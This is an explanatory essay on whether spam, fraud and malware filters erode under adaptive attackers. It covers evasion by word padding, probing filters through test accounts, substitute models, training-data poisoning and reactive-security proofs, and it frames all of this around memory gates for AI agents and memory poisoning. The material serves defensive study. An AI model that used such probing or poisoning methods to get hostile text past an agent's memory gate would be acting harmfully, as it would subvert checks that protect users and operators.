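# How spam, fraud and content filters hold up against attackers over decades, and what that implies for AI agent memory

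## What it means for a filter to hold or to erode

A filter is a program that lets some incoming items through and stops others. Mail providers run filters against spam, card companies against fraudulent payments, antivirus makers against malicious software (malware), and online platforms against content they ban. Attackers have tried to get past such filters for up to three decades, and the filters' owners have kept changing them in response. Researchers still disagree about whether a filter's error rate stabilizes under this pressure or keeps rising.

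Whether filters hold or erode matters for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. An agent that stores what it reads can act on one hostile text repeatedly, long after the text got past the filter on its memory (the "gate"). If gates erode as attackers learn how they work, an agent that was safe at launch becomes less safe the longer it runs, even if nobody changes it.

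### Scores, thresholds and four rates

A typical filter gives each item a score and stops the item if the score passes a threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* describes a model that rates one email 99% likely to be spam and another 51% likely. A threshold of 0.5 stops both, while 0.95 stops only the first. The score doesn't have to be a probability. SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, adds up points for every rule that a message matches, and according to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, it marks the message as spam at a total of 5.0 by default. Its documentation calls that default "quite aggressive", suitable for one person's mailbox but not for an internet provider.

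Four rates describe what happens next:

- The catch rate is the share of hostile items that the filter stops. Textbooks call it recall, or the true positive rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that the filter wrongly stops.
- Precision is the share of stopped items that really were hostile.
- The base rate is the share of all incoming items that are hostile.

The base rate is a fact about the traffic. The catch rate and the false positive rate are facts about how the filter treats each kind of item, and precision depends on all of them. With b for the base rate, c for the catch rate and f for the false positive rate:

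precision = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to a filter. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, introduces it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because false alarms among the many healthy people far outnumber correct positives.

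Accuracy, the share of all items that the filter sorts correctly, is of little use here. As Google points out, if 1% of items are hostile, a filter that stops nothing is 99% accurate.

### How precision can hide a failing filter

A filter's precision, the share of the messages it blocks that are spam, can barely change while far more spam gets through. Suppose a filter receives 45,000 spam messages and 55,000 legitimate ones. That is close to the real proportion, as the security company Kaspersky (2026), working from its own telemetry, put spam at 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025. If the filter catches 99.9% of the spam and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the legitimate mail, it lets 45 spam messages through and blocks 55 legitimate ones. If spammers then find a way around part of the filter and its catch rate drops to 90%, 4,500 spam messages get through, a hundred times as many, and about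 one in thirteen messages in the inbox is spam. Precision falls only from 99.88% to 99.86%.

The result is different when attacks are rare. If only 0.1% of the 100,000 items are hostile and the false positive rate stays the same, the filter stops about 100 legitimate items regardless of how many of the 100 hostile ones it catches. At a catch rate of 99%, roughly half of the items it stops are hostile, and at 50%, a third are.

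| Base rate | Catch rate | Hostile items missed | Legitimate items stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 99.9% | 45 | 55 | 99.88% |
| 45% | 90% | 4,500 | 55 | 99.86% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 1 | 100 | 49.8% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 50 | 100 | 33.4% |

The reason is easier to see in odds. The odds that a stopped item was hostile equal the odds that any incoming item is hostile, multiplied by c/f. For email, the odds are about 818 × c to one, so precision stays near 100% until the catch rate is close to zero. A filter that caught one spam message in ten would still have a precision of 98.8%. For the rare attacks, the odds are almost exactly c to one. Precision falls by a third while misses rise fiftyfold, so it still understates the damage.

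Axelsson found the same thing for systems that detect network break-ins. He imagined a small site with a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to real intrusions, and a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. If the system catches every intrusive record, 66% of its alarms are genuine. If it catches only 70% of them, the share of genuine alarms falls to 58%. The person reading the alarms would have a hard time noticing from that change that the system now misses 30% of the intrusive records.

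Inspecting what got through doesn't help much either when attacks are rare. In the second example, where half of the hostile items are missed, 99.95% of the passed items are still legitimate, so a checker would have to read about 2,000 of them to find each hostile one. Stopped items sit in a folder where anyone can count them, which is probably why defenders tend to have a figure for precision.

Precision can even rise while the filter gets worse. If hostile items go from 0.1% to 1% of traffic while the catch rate falls from 99% to 50%, precision rises from 50% to about 83%, but misses rise from 1 to 500 per 100,000 items. Base rates do vary widely in practice. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, combined one person's archive of spam from 2002 with his own legitimate mail and got weekly spam shares between 67% and 99%. In another user's one-month log, the daily share ranged from 32% to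 90%.

Test data with an inflated share of attacks can overstate a filter's precision. The filter for rare attacks, which catches 99% of them, would show 99.9% precision on a test set in which half the items were attacks. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends using precision and recall together for rare events, but warns that both can mislead if the test data contain an inflated share of hostile items. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces the base-rate fallacy back to work from 1980. It claims as new only its end-to-end measurement of the mechanism in a deployed dataset and some further results that follow from that measurement.

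### What happens when the defender moves the threshold

A defender who does notice the misses can lower the threshold, which stops more hostile and legitimate items alike. Suppose, for illustration, that a lower threshold in the email example brings the catch rate back from 90% to 99% but raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. Misses fall from 4,500 to 450, while the number of legitimate messages in the spam folder rises from 55 to 550. The spammers have still gained something even though the catch rate has nearly recovered, and the harm now falls on people whose legitimate mail disappears. With rare attacks, the same false positive rate would mean stopping 999 legitimate items to catch at most 100 hostile ones.

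How far a defender can take this depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For email, Fawcett judges a false positive to be usually far worse than a miss. He cites the technical head of a mail-filtering company, who argued that filtering even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose, because users then start checking their spam folders by hand. The defender can calculate a threshold from the relative harm of the two errors. If the score is a true probability and a false positive is k times as bad as a miss, the defender should stop an item only when its score is above k/(k + 1), which is about 0.91 for k = 10. One early spam filter that Fawcett mentions used 0.999, which treats losing one legitimate message as being as bad as letting 999 spam messages into the inbox.

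SpamAssassin's users get the same advice. jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* plots false positives and misses against the threshold and suggests a setting where false positives are well below misses. Apache SpamAssassin tells users who want a stricter filter to lower the threshold by 0.1 points at a time, to avoid a sudden jump in false positives.

Any claim that a filter holds needs both its catch rate and its false positive rate. A filter holds if both stay level through months or years of attack. It erodes if the catch rate falls at a given false positive rate, or if the defender has to block more and more legitimate items to maintain the catch rate.

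### Evasion, poisoning and drift

Attackers can alter the item being filtered or attack the filter itself. Evasion means changing a hostile item so that an existing filter passes it. Spammers did this by writing "v.ia.g.ra", or by splitting words with HTML comments, which the mail program does not display. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, describes the basic recipe against text filters as misspelling "bad" words and adding harmless "good" ones. An adaptive attacker is one who knows the defence, or who probes it and changes the attack based on the results.

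Training-data poisoning means feeding a filter misleading examples so that it learns the wrong rule. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's official list of terms, places poisoning in the training stage and evasion after the filter is in use. One of its examples is a 2008 attack on spam filters, in which researchers created "spam" full of long runs of words that are common in legitimate mail. A filter that trained on it began to block real messages, so the attack did harm through false positives without needing any spam to get through. Other kinds of poisoning make the filter wrong about only a few chosen items, and those are much harder to notice.

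The attacker doesn't always need to control the labels on the training examples. Vassilev and colleagues note that anyone can submit files to the shared platforms that malware filters learn from, and that antivirus signatures or other outside methods then label the files.

Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content stored in an agent's long-term memory. Unlike training-data poisoning, it need not involve any training. The planted text can evade the gate without changing the gate's rule.

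Incoming items also change for reasons unrelated to the filter. In April 2003, a flood of spam advertised playing cards with the faces of "Iraq's Most Wanted". The campaign soon died down, and Fawcett found that few of its words retained much value for predicting spam. This is natural drift, because the spam changed when the product came and went, not because spammers were evading a filter. Adversarial drift is change that attackers cause by reacting to the filter. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, give three marks of it: only the hostile items change, the change depends on which filter is in use, and it counts only if it makes that filter perform worse. A defender who picks a different filter will therefore face different drift, and so has some influence over how attacks change.

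In practice, the two kinds of change occur together. Like other software developers, malware writers fix bugs, add functions and adapt their programs to new environments, but they also alter them to avoid detectors. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists both among the ways malware families evolve. An old filter's poor performance on new items is therefore weak evidence that attackers have succeeded, because the ordinary changes alone might have caused it.

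### Frozen and maintained filters

A frozen filter stays as it was at release, while a maintained filter keeps getting new labels, rules, features or retraining. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether filters decay disappears once people specify which kind they mean.

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares frozen and retrained malware classifiers in 400 laboratory experiments. The classifier stayed frozen in 80 experiments, was retrained on a schedule in another 80, and was retrained only when a separate detector signalled drift in the other 240. Retraining on a signal gave much higher accuracy than no retraining, and only slightly lower accuracy than the fixed schedule. But no attacker was probing the models and adjusting to each new version, so we can learn from the result about keeping up with drift, but rather little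 about withstanding an attacker who adapts.

Retraining also has a limit. Sethi and Kantardzic describe adversaries who have learned enough about the training data to imitate legitimate items perfectly. Malicious and legitimate items then overlap on every feature the filter measures, so retraining on those features cannot separate them. Somebody has to examine samples by hand and find something new to measure. Even ordinary retraining needs fresh labels, which are slow and expensive to get from human experts.

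Maintaining a filter can also make it vulnerable. If it keeps learning from live traffic, attackers may be able to poison its training data by writing some of that traffic, which they can't do once a filter stops learning. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of detectors that guard industrial control systems. Operators retrain them on data from the running plant to account for gradual changes in its signals, and an attacker can use that retraining to teach the detector to ignore a later attack.

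### Three meanings of "stabilise"

People who say that a filter has stabilised may mean that its error rate (the catch rate and the false positive rate) is steady, or that the total harm is steady. Total harm also depends on the volume of attacks. A spam filter with a constant catch rate of 99.9% lets through 45 of 45,000 spam messages, but 450 of 450,000. Harm depends too on how much damage each miss does, since one forged payment order can do more harm than many unwanted advertisements, and on displacement, the movement of attacks to another channel, target or method when one is blocked. A bank's card filter might work as well as ever while its customers lose the same money through phone calls.

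People who say that a filter holds may instead mean that the cost of defence is steady. A filter can keep the same error rate for ten years because its owners now retrain it every day instead of every month and employ more staff to label examples. Someone who looks only at the error rate will say that this filter holds, but the people paying for it may feel that it is slipping. The assessment should also include the burden that false positives place on legitimate users, which budgets seldom cover.

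There are three main positions on how filters fare against attackers over time. The first is that attackers keep wearing filters down. Fawcett wrote that, whatever new abilities filters gain, it is only a matter of time before spammers get round them. The second is that a filter holds a steady error rate for as long as its owners maintain it, and only filters left unchanged get worse. The third is that attackers give up or go elsewhere when the next attack costs more than it brings in, so costs on both sides determine the level at which attacks settle.

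## The case that attackers keep wearing filters down

The view that attackers keep wearing filters down comes largely from people who watched spam change in the early 2000s. Fawcett described the sequence in 2003. Early spam had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", so mail programs could discard it by checking the headers. When filters began to scan the body for words like "viagra", spammers put punctuation and invisible HTML inside those words. Some filters then removed these insertions and counted them as further evidence of spam. Spammers also knew that filters weighed every word statistically, so they padded their messages with ordinary English words that the recipient would barely notice.

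Fawcett saw no reason for this to stop. Spammers have a strong interest in making spam look like legitimate mail, so every improvement in a filter gives them a reason to change again. He saw the two sides adapting to each other in the same way in payment fraud, in shopping bots that collect merchants' prices, and in the music industry's fight with file-sharing networks. He also expected defenders to spend less effort on better learning algorithms and more on finding new things to measure, because spammers would keep distorting the old ones.

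Later papers also describe a contest that never ends. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, describe the attacker as being in "a never-ending arms race with the defender". Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, describe a cycle that "continues in perpetuity". The attacker studies the filter and alters hostile items to get past it, for instance by writing "che4p" for "cheap". The designer then collects the new items and retrains the filter or adds features to it. Biggio and colleagues call this the reactive arms race. The defender is always late because some hostile items have to get through before the designer has anything new to train on.

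They recommend a proactive version, in which the designer simulates attacks and fixes the weaknesses before release. But they claim only that this delays each step of the reactive race, because attackers need more time, skill and resources to find the next gap.

Biggio and colleagues use image spam as their example. In 2006, spammers began to send their text as pictures, which text filters couldn't read. Defenders extracted the words with character recognition and kept signatures of known images, and spammers defeated both by adding random noise to the pictures. Researchers responded with classifiers trained on visual features. Image spam later declined, but Biggio and colleagues don't settle how much the filters contributed, because pictures also took spammers more time and bandwidth. The episode fits the cycle until the last step, when spammers mostly stopped sending pictures.

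### A game between a filter and a spammer

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the contest between a spam filter and an attacker as a formal game. In the paper's experiments, the defender gains 1 point for every message the filter sorts correctly and loses 1 for every spam message that gets through. The defender also loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the run, for every legitimate message the filter blocks. The attacker gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through but loses points for every change made to a message, for example 1 point per added word.

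The defender moves first, with a naive Bayes filter that takes no account of attackers. The filter gives each word a score for how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, and adds up the scores as if the words were independent. The attacker then looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets each blocked message past the filter, and makes them if they cost less than they earn.

Suppose a filter adds up the scores of the words in a message and blocks any message with a total above 2. Assume that half of all mail is spam and that absent words don't affect the total. Each score is the natural logarithm of how many times as common the word is in spam as in legitimate mail, so a word at +3 is about 20 times as common in spam. A message with two spam words, scored +3 and +2, has a total of 5, which means a 99% probability of spam. Adding one innocent word with a score of −2 lowers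 the total to 3, which the filter still blocks. Adding a second lowers it to 1, and the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged, although the filter still calculates a 73% probability of spam. Adding the two words lowers the spammer's payoff by 2 points, while getting the message through raises it by 20.

Suppose the defender labels the messages that got through and retrains the filter. Each innocent word used to appear in 15% of legitimate messages and 2% of spam, which gives the score of −2. If spammers add the words to half of their messages, the words become more than three times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and each word's score rises to about +1.2. The disguised message now totals 7.4, so the filter blocks it. But the filter also blocks a legitimate message that contains both words and no others that affect its score, because it totals 2.4. The spammer can then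 switch to two other innocent words.

Dalvi and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't have to wait for new labels. For each incoming message, their adjusted filter works out what original spam an attacker would have disguised this way, and adds the probability of that original to the probability that the message is spam. In the example, removing both innocent words recovers the original, with its total of 5. Removing only one gives 3, which is still above the threshold, so the spammer needed both. The same reasoning helps the filter avoid mistaking legitimate mail for disguised spam. If a message would still pass without one of its innocent words, an attacker trying to add as few words as possible would not have added that word, so the filter doesn't treat it as part of a disguise.

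They tested this on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam. With the penalty for blocking legitimate mail set at 10, the results were as follows:

| What the spammer does | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Adds words at a flat price | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words priced by length | 477 | 94 |
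| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

A filter that caught about 80% of undisguised spam caught none once the spammer could add up to 20 well-chosen words. The adjusted filter regained all of the detection rate lost to added words, with no false positives, but only part of what was lost to synonyms.

The recovery depends on the spammer behaving as the model predicts. Under the paper's formula, the adjusted filter gives no weight to the possibility that someone would send blatant spam when an easy disguise was available. This is why it made fewer false positives than the ordinary filter, but it also means that a careless spammer who sent the undisguised original would get through.

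### What happens when the game goes on

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over many rounds. In each round, the attacker trained a copy of the current filter on the filter's decisions, then disguised the spam to get past that copy. The defender's score kept alternating between two values, and the two sides never reached an equilibrium, a state in which neither gains by changing its strategy alone. When spammers overused a word, the filter stopped treating it as a sign of legitimate mail. Once they dropped it, it became a sign of legitimate mail again, and they went back to using it.

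This supports erosion less than it first appears to. The score alternates between the same two values rather than getting steadily worse, and the adjusted filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round. Dalvi and colleagues also state a theorem that a simplified game, in which each change either takes one unit of effort or is impossible, always has an equilibrium, but they leave open whether the general game has one. The defender still has to keep responding, and they wrote that people will always have to step in regularly because adversaries are resourceful and unpredictable.

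### Learning the filter by probing it

This game assumes that the spammer knows the score of every word. Lowd and Meek called that unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) and asked how much an attacker could learn by trial. Their attacker has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit others to see whether they pass. The attacker tries to find a passing message that is nearly as close as possible to the one they want to send, without necessarily working out the whole filter. Lowd and Meek gave efficient methods for doing this against linear filters, such as naive Bayes, which add up weighted features.

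In the worked example, a spammer can use the filter's verdicts to find words that disguise spam, without seeing any scores. A message with both spam words and one innocent word totals 3, which is just enough for the filter to block it. The spammer can add any candidate word to that message and send it to a test account. If it arrives, the word's score is −1 or lower. By repeating this with a list of words, the spammer can build a stock of good disguises.

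Attackers do much better when they get feedback from the filter. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek compare active attacks, which use test messages to get that feedback, with passive attacks, which don't. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Lowd and Meek found that adding random or common words without feedback failed against a naive Bayes filter. Most random dictionary words are rare in legitimate mail, so they do little to make a message look innocent.

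An attacker can also practise on a substitute filter. Biggio and colleagues trained one on separate data and used it to design hostile items that reliably evaded the real filter, including in tests on malicious PDF files. Their attacker knew the real filter's features and learning method, but not the trained filter itself.

An attacker with full knowledge of a spam filter needs to make few changes to evade it. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, trained eight spam filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. The filters used two learning methods and vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. They performed about equally well when nobody attacked them, so testing without attacks would have given the designer no reason to prefer one over another. An attacker who knew the weight each filter gave to every word needed to add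 or obscure only 30 to 50 words per message to get all the spam past any of them, even when the filter was strict enough to block 10% of legitimate mail.

### Turning the repairs against the defender

Defenders respond to attacks mainly by retraining the filter, which exposes it to poisoning, where attackers tamper with the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov point out that most learning algorithms assume well-behaved training data, which is often not what they get when an attacker can supply some of it. They crafted training examples that caused a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, to make more mistakes on new items.

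In the worked example, spammers accidentally poisoned the filter's training data, because retraining on their disguised messages made two ordinary words suspicious. An attacker can also do this on purpose. Virus Bulletin describes two tests in which common words planted in spam cut a filter's precision, from 84% to 67% in one and from 94% to 84% in the other. In the first test, the share of legitimate messages in the spam folder rose from about a sixth to a third.

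The researchers who ran those tests suggested ignoring common words, or moving the scores of words an attacker could easily guess towards neutral. Both should help, but they also discard information the filter uses to recognise legitimate mail.

### When hostile and legitimate items overlap

Retraining cannot help when hostile items match legitimate ones on everything the filter measures. Sethi and Kantardzic credit this idea to Kantchelian and colleagues, who named such attacks "data nullification" in 2013.

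Their toy example has two features, each either 0 or 1. Legitimate items are (1,1) and hostile items are (0,0). If the filter checks both features, an attacker who probes it for long enough learns that both matter and submits (1,1), an exact copy of a legitimate item. If the filter checks only the first feature, evasion is easier because both (1,0) and (1,1) pass. But the attacker can't learn from the filter's verdicts that the second feature matters, so some attacks will probably arrive as (1,0), which the defender can still distinguish from legitimate items.

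Sethi and colleagues argue that restrictive filters are harder to evade, but that an attacker who gets past one has learned enough to blend in with legitimate traffic. The defender then has trouble noticing the attack, let alone training the filter against it.

Sethi and Kantardzic propose splitting the informative features between two models. One decides what gets through, and the other runs in secret and affects no decisions. An attacker who probes the system learns to satisfy only the visible model, so rising disagreement between the two is a sign that someone is evading the filter. The defender then pays for labels and retrains. The split weakens resistance to the first attack but improves the chance of recovering from it. It works only if the defender has enough good features to build two competent models.

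### Knowledge, attempts and rewording

The assumption that attackers have full knowledge of the filter is the easiest to dispute and probably the least important. Biggio and colleagues concede that it may be too pessimistic and use it to find the worst case. Huang, Joseph and colleagues also discuss limits on what attackers know and can do, which vary with the application. But attackers who get enough attempts can make up for much of the missing knowledge by probing the filter and using substitute filters.

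Some filters are harder to probe than others. A spammer can open an account with a large mail provider and send test messages to it, and Sethi and colleagues note that probing needs only an ordinary user's access. Against a company's private filter, the spammer may never learn which messages arrived. Probing with a stolen payment card is harder still, because the bank may cancel the card after a few odd purchases. What an attacker learns also goes out of date when the filter changes, which is one reason Fawcett suggested that defenders update faster and conceal or disguise their methods. Some filters pick at random among several trained models to make their verdicts harder to learn from, though Sethi and colleagues note that this randomness can make a filter less accurate when nobody is attacking it.

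Unlimited rewording matters most for the overlap case. Adding words is easy because it leaves the sales pitch intact, but changing the pitch itself is harder. When spammers in the Dalvi experiment could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter still blocked 73 of the 481 spam messages. A skilled writer would have done better than a synonym list, and language models have made that skill easy to obtain. But Dalvi and colleagues observe that a spammer won't change a message so much that it no longer helps sell the product. A hostile item has to keep whatever makes it useful to the attacker, such as a link, working code or a request for money. Complete overlap is therefore a danger mainly where the filter doesn't measure that part, or where legitimate items contain the same thing.

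*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) raises a broader objection. A gradient shows which small changes would lower a filter's score fastest, and Biggio and colleagues used gradients to design their attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that actual attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that researchers should model attackers' costs more carefully. If so, laboratory attacks are poor evidence of what deployed filters face.

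The objection weakens the experiments more than Fawcett's argument. The spammers he described split words with punctuation and padded their messages with everyday English, which requires no calculus. Attackers may use such crude methods because they are enough to beat filters, or because better attacks cost more than they bring in. Blocking the crude methods would help show which explanation is right. If attackers then switch to more sophisticated methods and succeed, Fawcett is right. If they leave, the price of an attack matters more than whether one exists.

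The argument for erosion best supports the narrow claim that a determined attacker can usually find a way past a filter that stays the same. It offers much weaker evidence about how quickly this happens. A gap that takes spammers a month to find does little lasting harm if the defender closes it in a day, and neither the game nor the laboratory attacks measure how fast attackers find gaps or how fast defenders close them.

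## The case that a maintained filter holds steady

A filter's error rate can stay level even if attackers keep finding gaps, as long as defenders close each gap quickly. People who expect defenders to keep this up indefinitely argue that spammers are limited in what they can send, and that a large mail provider hears about a new trick from the first users who receive it.

### The message still has to arrive

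In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) argued that spammers can get round any other barrier but still have to deliver their message, so software that recognises the message will stop them. Graham, a programmer, had built a filter that used the words in an email to estimate how likely it was to be spam. He trained it on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and reported that it missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages in his own mail and blocked nothing legitimate.

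Graham expected spammers to respond, and compared most earlier techniques to pesticides that breed resistant insects. His own filter would keep learning. If spammers misspelt a suspicious word, the misspelling would soon count against them even more than the original, because it hardly ever occurs in legitimate mail. To beat the filter for good, they would have to make spam look like each recipient's ordinary mail and change the servers and software that leave traces in the headers. Graham thought this would reduce spam to a bland sentence and a link. Few people would respond to that, so he predicted spammers would eventually stop.

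They didn't, but Graham's argument about filters doesn't depend on that forecast. It requires only that the sales message stay recognisable, which is a little less certain than he suggested. Cormack (2008) agrees in *Email Spam Filtering*, a review of the research, that the payload, the part that someone has to act on, may help filters identify spam. But spammers can hide it. In one of Cormack's examples, the email contains an odd phrase like "platypus race", and curious recipients who search for it find the spammer's page or advertisement. A filter has little evidence against the phrase until people report it.

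### How fast spam changes

Graham's plan works only if filters learn at least as fast as spam changes. Terry Sullivan analysed about 2,500 messages collected over two and a half years and found that spam changed very slowly, contrary to common belief. He presented his results at a spam conference at MIT in January 2004, and likened the pattern to "punctuated equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology for long stable periods broken by bursts of change. Juntunen (2004), who had supplied the spam, passed the finding on to the developers of SpamBayes, another spam filter, when one of them warned against testing on old messages.

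Sullivan's data recorded which SpamAssassin rules each message matched. He used principal component analysis, which condenses many overlapping measurements into a few composite ones, and found that two composites preserved 86% of the information. Montanaro (2004), replying on the developers' mailing list, said he didn't know how much spam those two composites would catch, especially with legitimate mail mixed in, but guessed it was far less than the 99% or more that a useful filter needs. Juntunen agreed, and said he meant only that spammers change tactics more slowly than people assume.

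The method probably makes spam look more stable than it is. SpamAssassin's rules detect only what their writers thought to look for, so a trick that no rule covers doesn't show up as a change. The messages also came from one person's mail.

Data from Hotmail, Microsoft's mail service, show faster change. According to notes on Apache's wiki from a talk by Microsoft's Geoff Hulten, the average spam message used 1.33 evasion tricks in 2003 and 1.73 in 2004. One trick, adding harmless links, was absent in 2003 and appeared in 10% of spam in 2004.

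*Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) reports that some of these tricks lasted and others didn't. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail disguised words by writing letters as HTML codes. Legitimate mail rarely does this, so the trick was easy to detect, and spammers had dropped it by 2004. Spammers also split words with invisible HTML tags, which can be done in many ways. The share of spam using this trick rose from 7% to 15% over the same period.

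Goodman and colleagues concluded that spam had stabilised as a tolerable annoyance for users, even though it had grown from about 10% of email in 1998 to as much as 80%. The people building filters still faced a continuing battle. Heckerman, a co-author, had worked on Microsoft's own filters, so the favourable part of this conclusion comes partly from the defenders. Goodman and colleagues couldn't tell whether spam was getting harder to filter or whether spammers were rotating through the same tricks. Rotation would help the defender, because a filter can keep what it learned about a trick until the trick comes back. But they also found that filters trained on recent spam did much better than those trained on mail even a few weeks old, so users had a stable inbox only because somebody kept retraining the filter.

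Cormack's review a year later called the filters of its time "remarkably effective" and reported that they misclassified roughly 2% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate mail in laboratory tests. It describes the view that filters become obsolete as quickly as people invent them as a common belief, not a finding. It leaves open whether cleverer spam will make filters less effective.

### The defender's advantages

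Spammers send the same message to many people, so the first recipients can warn the rest. By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message as spam or legitimate. Cormack describes a related method, collaborative filtering, in which separate filters share their verdicts. This can expose private mail, and malicious participants can submit false reports.

Defenders have also become much faster at training new filters from labelled examples. Microsoft trained its first filter on mail that 20 users had labelled by hand, then didn't update it for many months. By 2007, its researchers could train a new one on more than a million messages in about an hour. Faster retraining limits how much spam gets through each gap in a filter. A spammer who sends a million messages an hour through a gap delivers 720 million if it stays open for 30 days, but 24 million if it closes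 after one. But spammers had sped up too. Goodman and colleagues mention techniques that worked well on years of old data but that spammers had adapted to within a week of release.

Some features are harder to fake than words. A spammer can easily reword a message, but it still has to come from a network address, and providers keep records of which addresses have sent spam. Spammers got round this by renting hijacked computers, which cost as little as $3 a month each. Newer standards let a provider check that a message came from the domain it names. Spammers were among the first to adopt one of these standards, by registering new domains, but a new domain has no history of legitimate mail. Payment details should be harder still to replace, since anyone selling goods by spam needs a way to collect the money.

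A single fix at a large provider protects all its customers at once. But a disguise that gets spam through to a spammer's test account also works on all of them. Providers therefore also compare incoming mail with known spam, so a spammer has to find a disguise that works and then vary every copy. Graham preferred to give each user a filter trained on that user's own mail. He received a lot of email about the programming language Lisp, so the word "Lisp" was almost enough to get a message through his filter. A spammer can't easily guess such words for millions of people.

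### A proof that reacting can be enough

Biggio and colleagues recommend looking for weaknesses in advance, because defenders who wait for attacks are always late. But in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) studied a defender who starts out knowing nothing and gradually moves resources towards whatever attackers use. They proved that, under certain conditions, this defender does almost as well over many attacks as the best fixed plan that someone with complete knowledge of the system could have made in advance.

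The model is a map of the states an attacker can put a system into and the steps between them. For example, an attacker might break into a web server and from there reach a database of credit card numbers. Each state has a reward, which the attacker collects on reaching it. The defender divides a budget B among the steps. Spending d(e) on step e makes it cost the attacker d(e)/w(e), where w(e) is the step's "attack surface", or how hard it is to defend. Barth and colleagues compare attack surface to the width of a hallway, because the same number of bricks builds a lower wall across a wider hallway.

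attacker's profit = rewards collected − sum of d(e)/w(e) over the steps used

In each round, the defender divides the budget. The attacker sees the division and then chooses any attack, rational or not. Afterwards, the defender learns which steps the attacker used and how wide they are, but not what the attacker gained. The defender spends nothing on steps that the attacker hasn't used yet.

After t attacks, the defender gives each step that attackers have used a share of the budget proportional to

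β^(−n(e)/w(e)), with β = 1 / (1 + √(2 ln k / (t + 1)))

Here n(e) is the number of attacks that have used step e, and k is the number of different steps seen. Once k is at least 2, β is below 1, so each attack on a step increases that step's weight, and the increase is larger if the step is narrow. As attacks accumulate, β gets closer to 1 and each new attack has less effect.

Suppose there are two ways in, A and B, both of width 1. After three attacks through A and one through B, β is about 0.66, and the rule puts 70% of the budget on A and 30% on B. If the next attack comes through B, the defender moves only part of the budget there, leaving 60% on A and 40% on B.

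Barth and colleagues prove that, after T attacks on a system with m possible steps,

average profit under this rule − average profit under any fixed plan ≤ B√(ln m / 2T) + B(ln m + r)/T

where r is the average of 1/w(e). The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows. With 100 steps of width 1, the attacker's extra profit per attack is at most 21% of B after 100 attacks, 5% after 1,000 and 0.5% after 100,000. The number of steps matters little because it enters through a logarithm. With 10,000 steps instead of 100, the limit after 1,000 attacks rises only from 5% to 8%.

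A second theorem concerns the attacker's return, meaning total rewards divided by total costs. For any α above zero, the return under the rule is at most 1 + α times the return under the best fixed plan, provided that

T ≥ [(13/√2)(1 + 1/α)W]² × ln m

where W is the total width of the steps open to an attacker at the start. This can require a great many attacks. With W = 10 and m = 100, getting within 10% of the best plan is guaranteed only after about 4.7 million. A large mail provider sees that many, but a company that suffers a few break-ins a year never will. The rule may do well much sooner than the guarantee requires, but Barth and colleagues show that no purely reactive rule can improve much on it in the worst case. If an attacker chooses between two equal ways in by tossing a coin, past attacks are no help in predicting the next one, while a planner with perfect foresight would have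 guarded whichever came up more often.

Reacting can also beat planning when the planner doesn't know what attackers want. If ten targets look the same but only one contains anything valuable, an uninformed planner has to spread the budget over all ten. The attacker then gets ten times the return that an informed planner would have allowed. A reactive defender learns which target matters by seeing which one is attacked.

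### Conditions of the proof

The proof is only useful if the defender can survive individual attacks, because the bound limits an average and the first attack through any new step meets no defence there. A company can learn from losing some card numbers, but not from a loss that destroys it. Barth and colleagues say that reactive defence is a poor fit for such fatal attacks. The defender has to guard against them in advance, even without evidence that anyone will try one.

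The defender must also be able to move the budget freely. People who label spam can switch to a new scam the same day, but a provider can't make other companies adopt a new email standard that quickly. And the defender has to see the attacks. Users notice most of the spam that reaches them, but a victim who believes a fraudulent message won't report it, at least not at first.

The model also assumes that an attacker's costs rise in proportion to spending on defence. Barth and colleagues think this is reasonable for a manager dividing a security budget, but not for individual patches, which close a hole only once finished. The proof requires every width to be at least 1.

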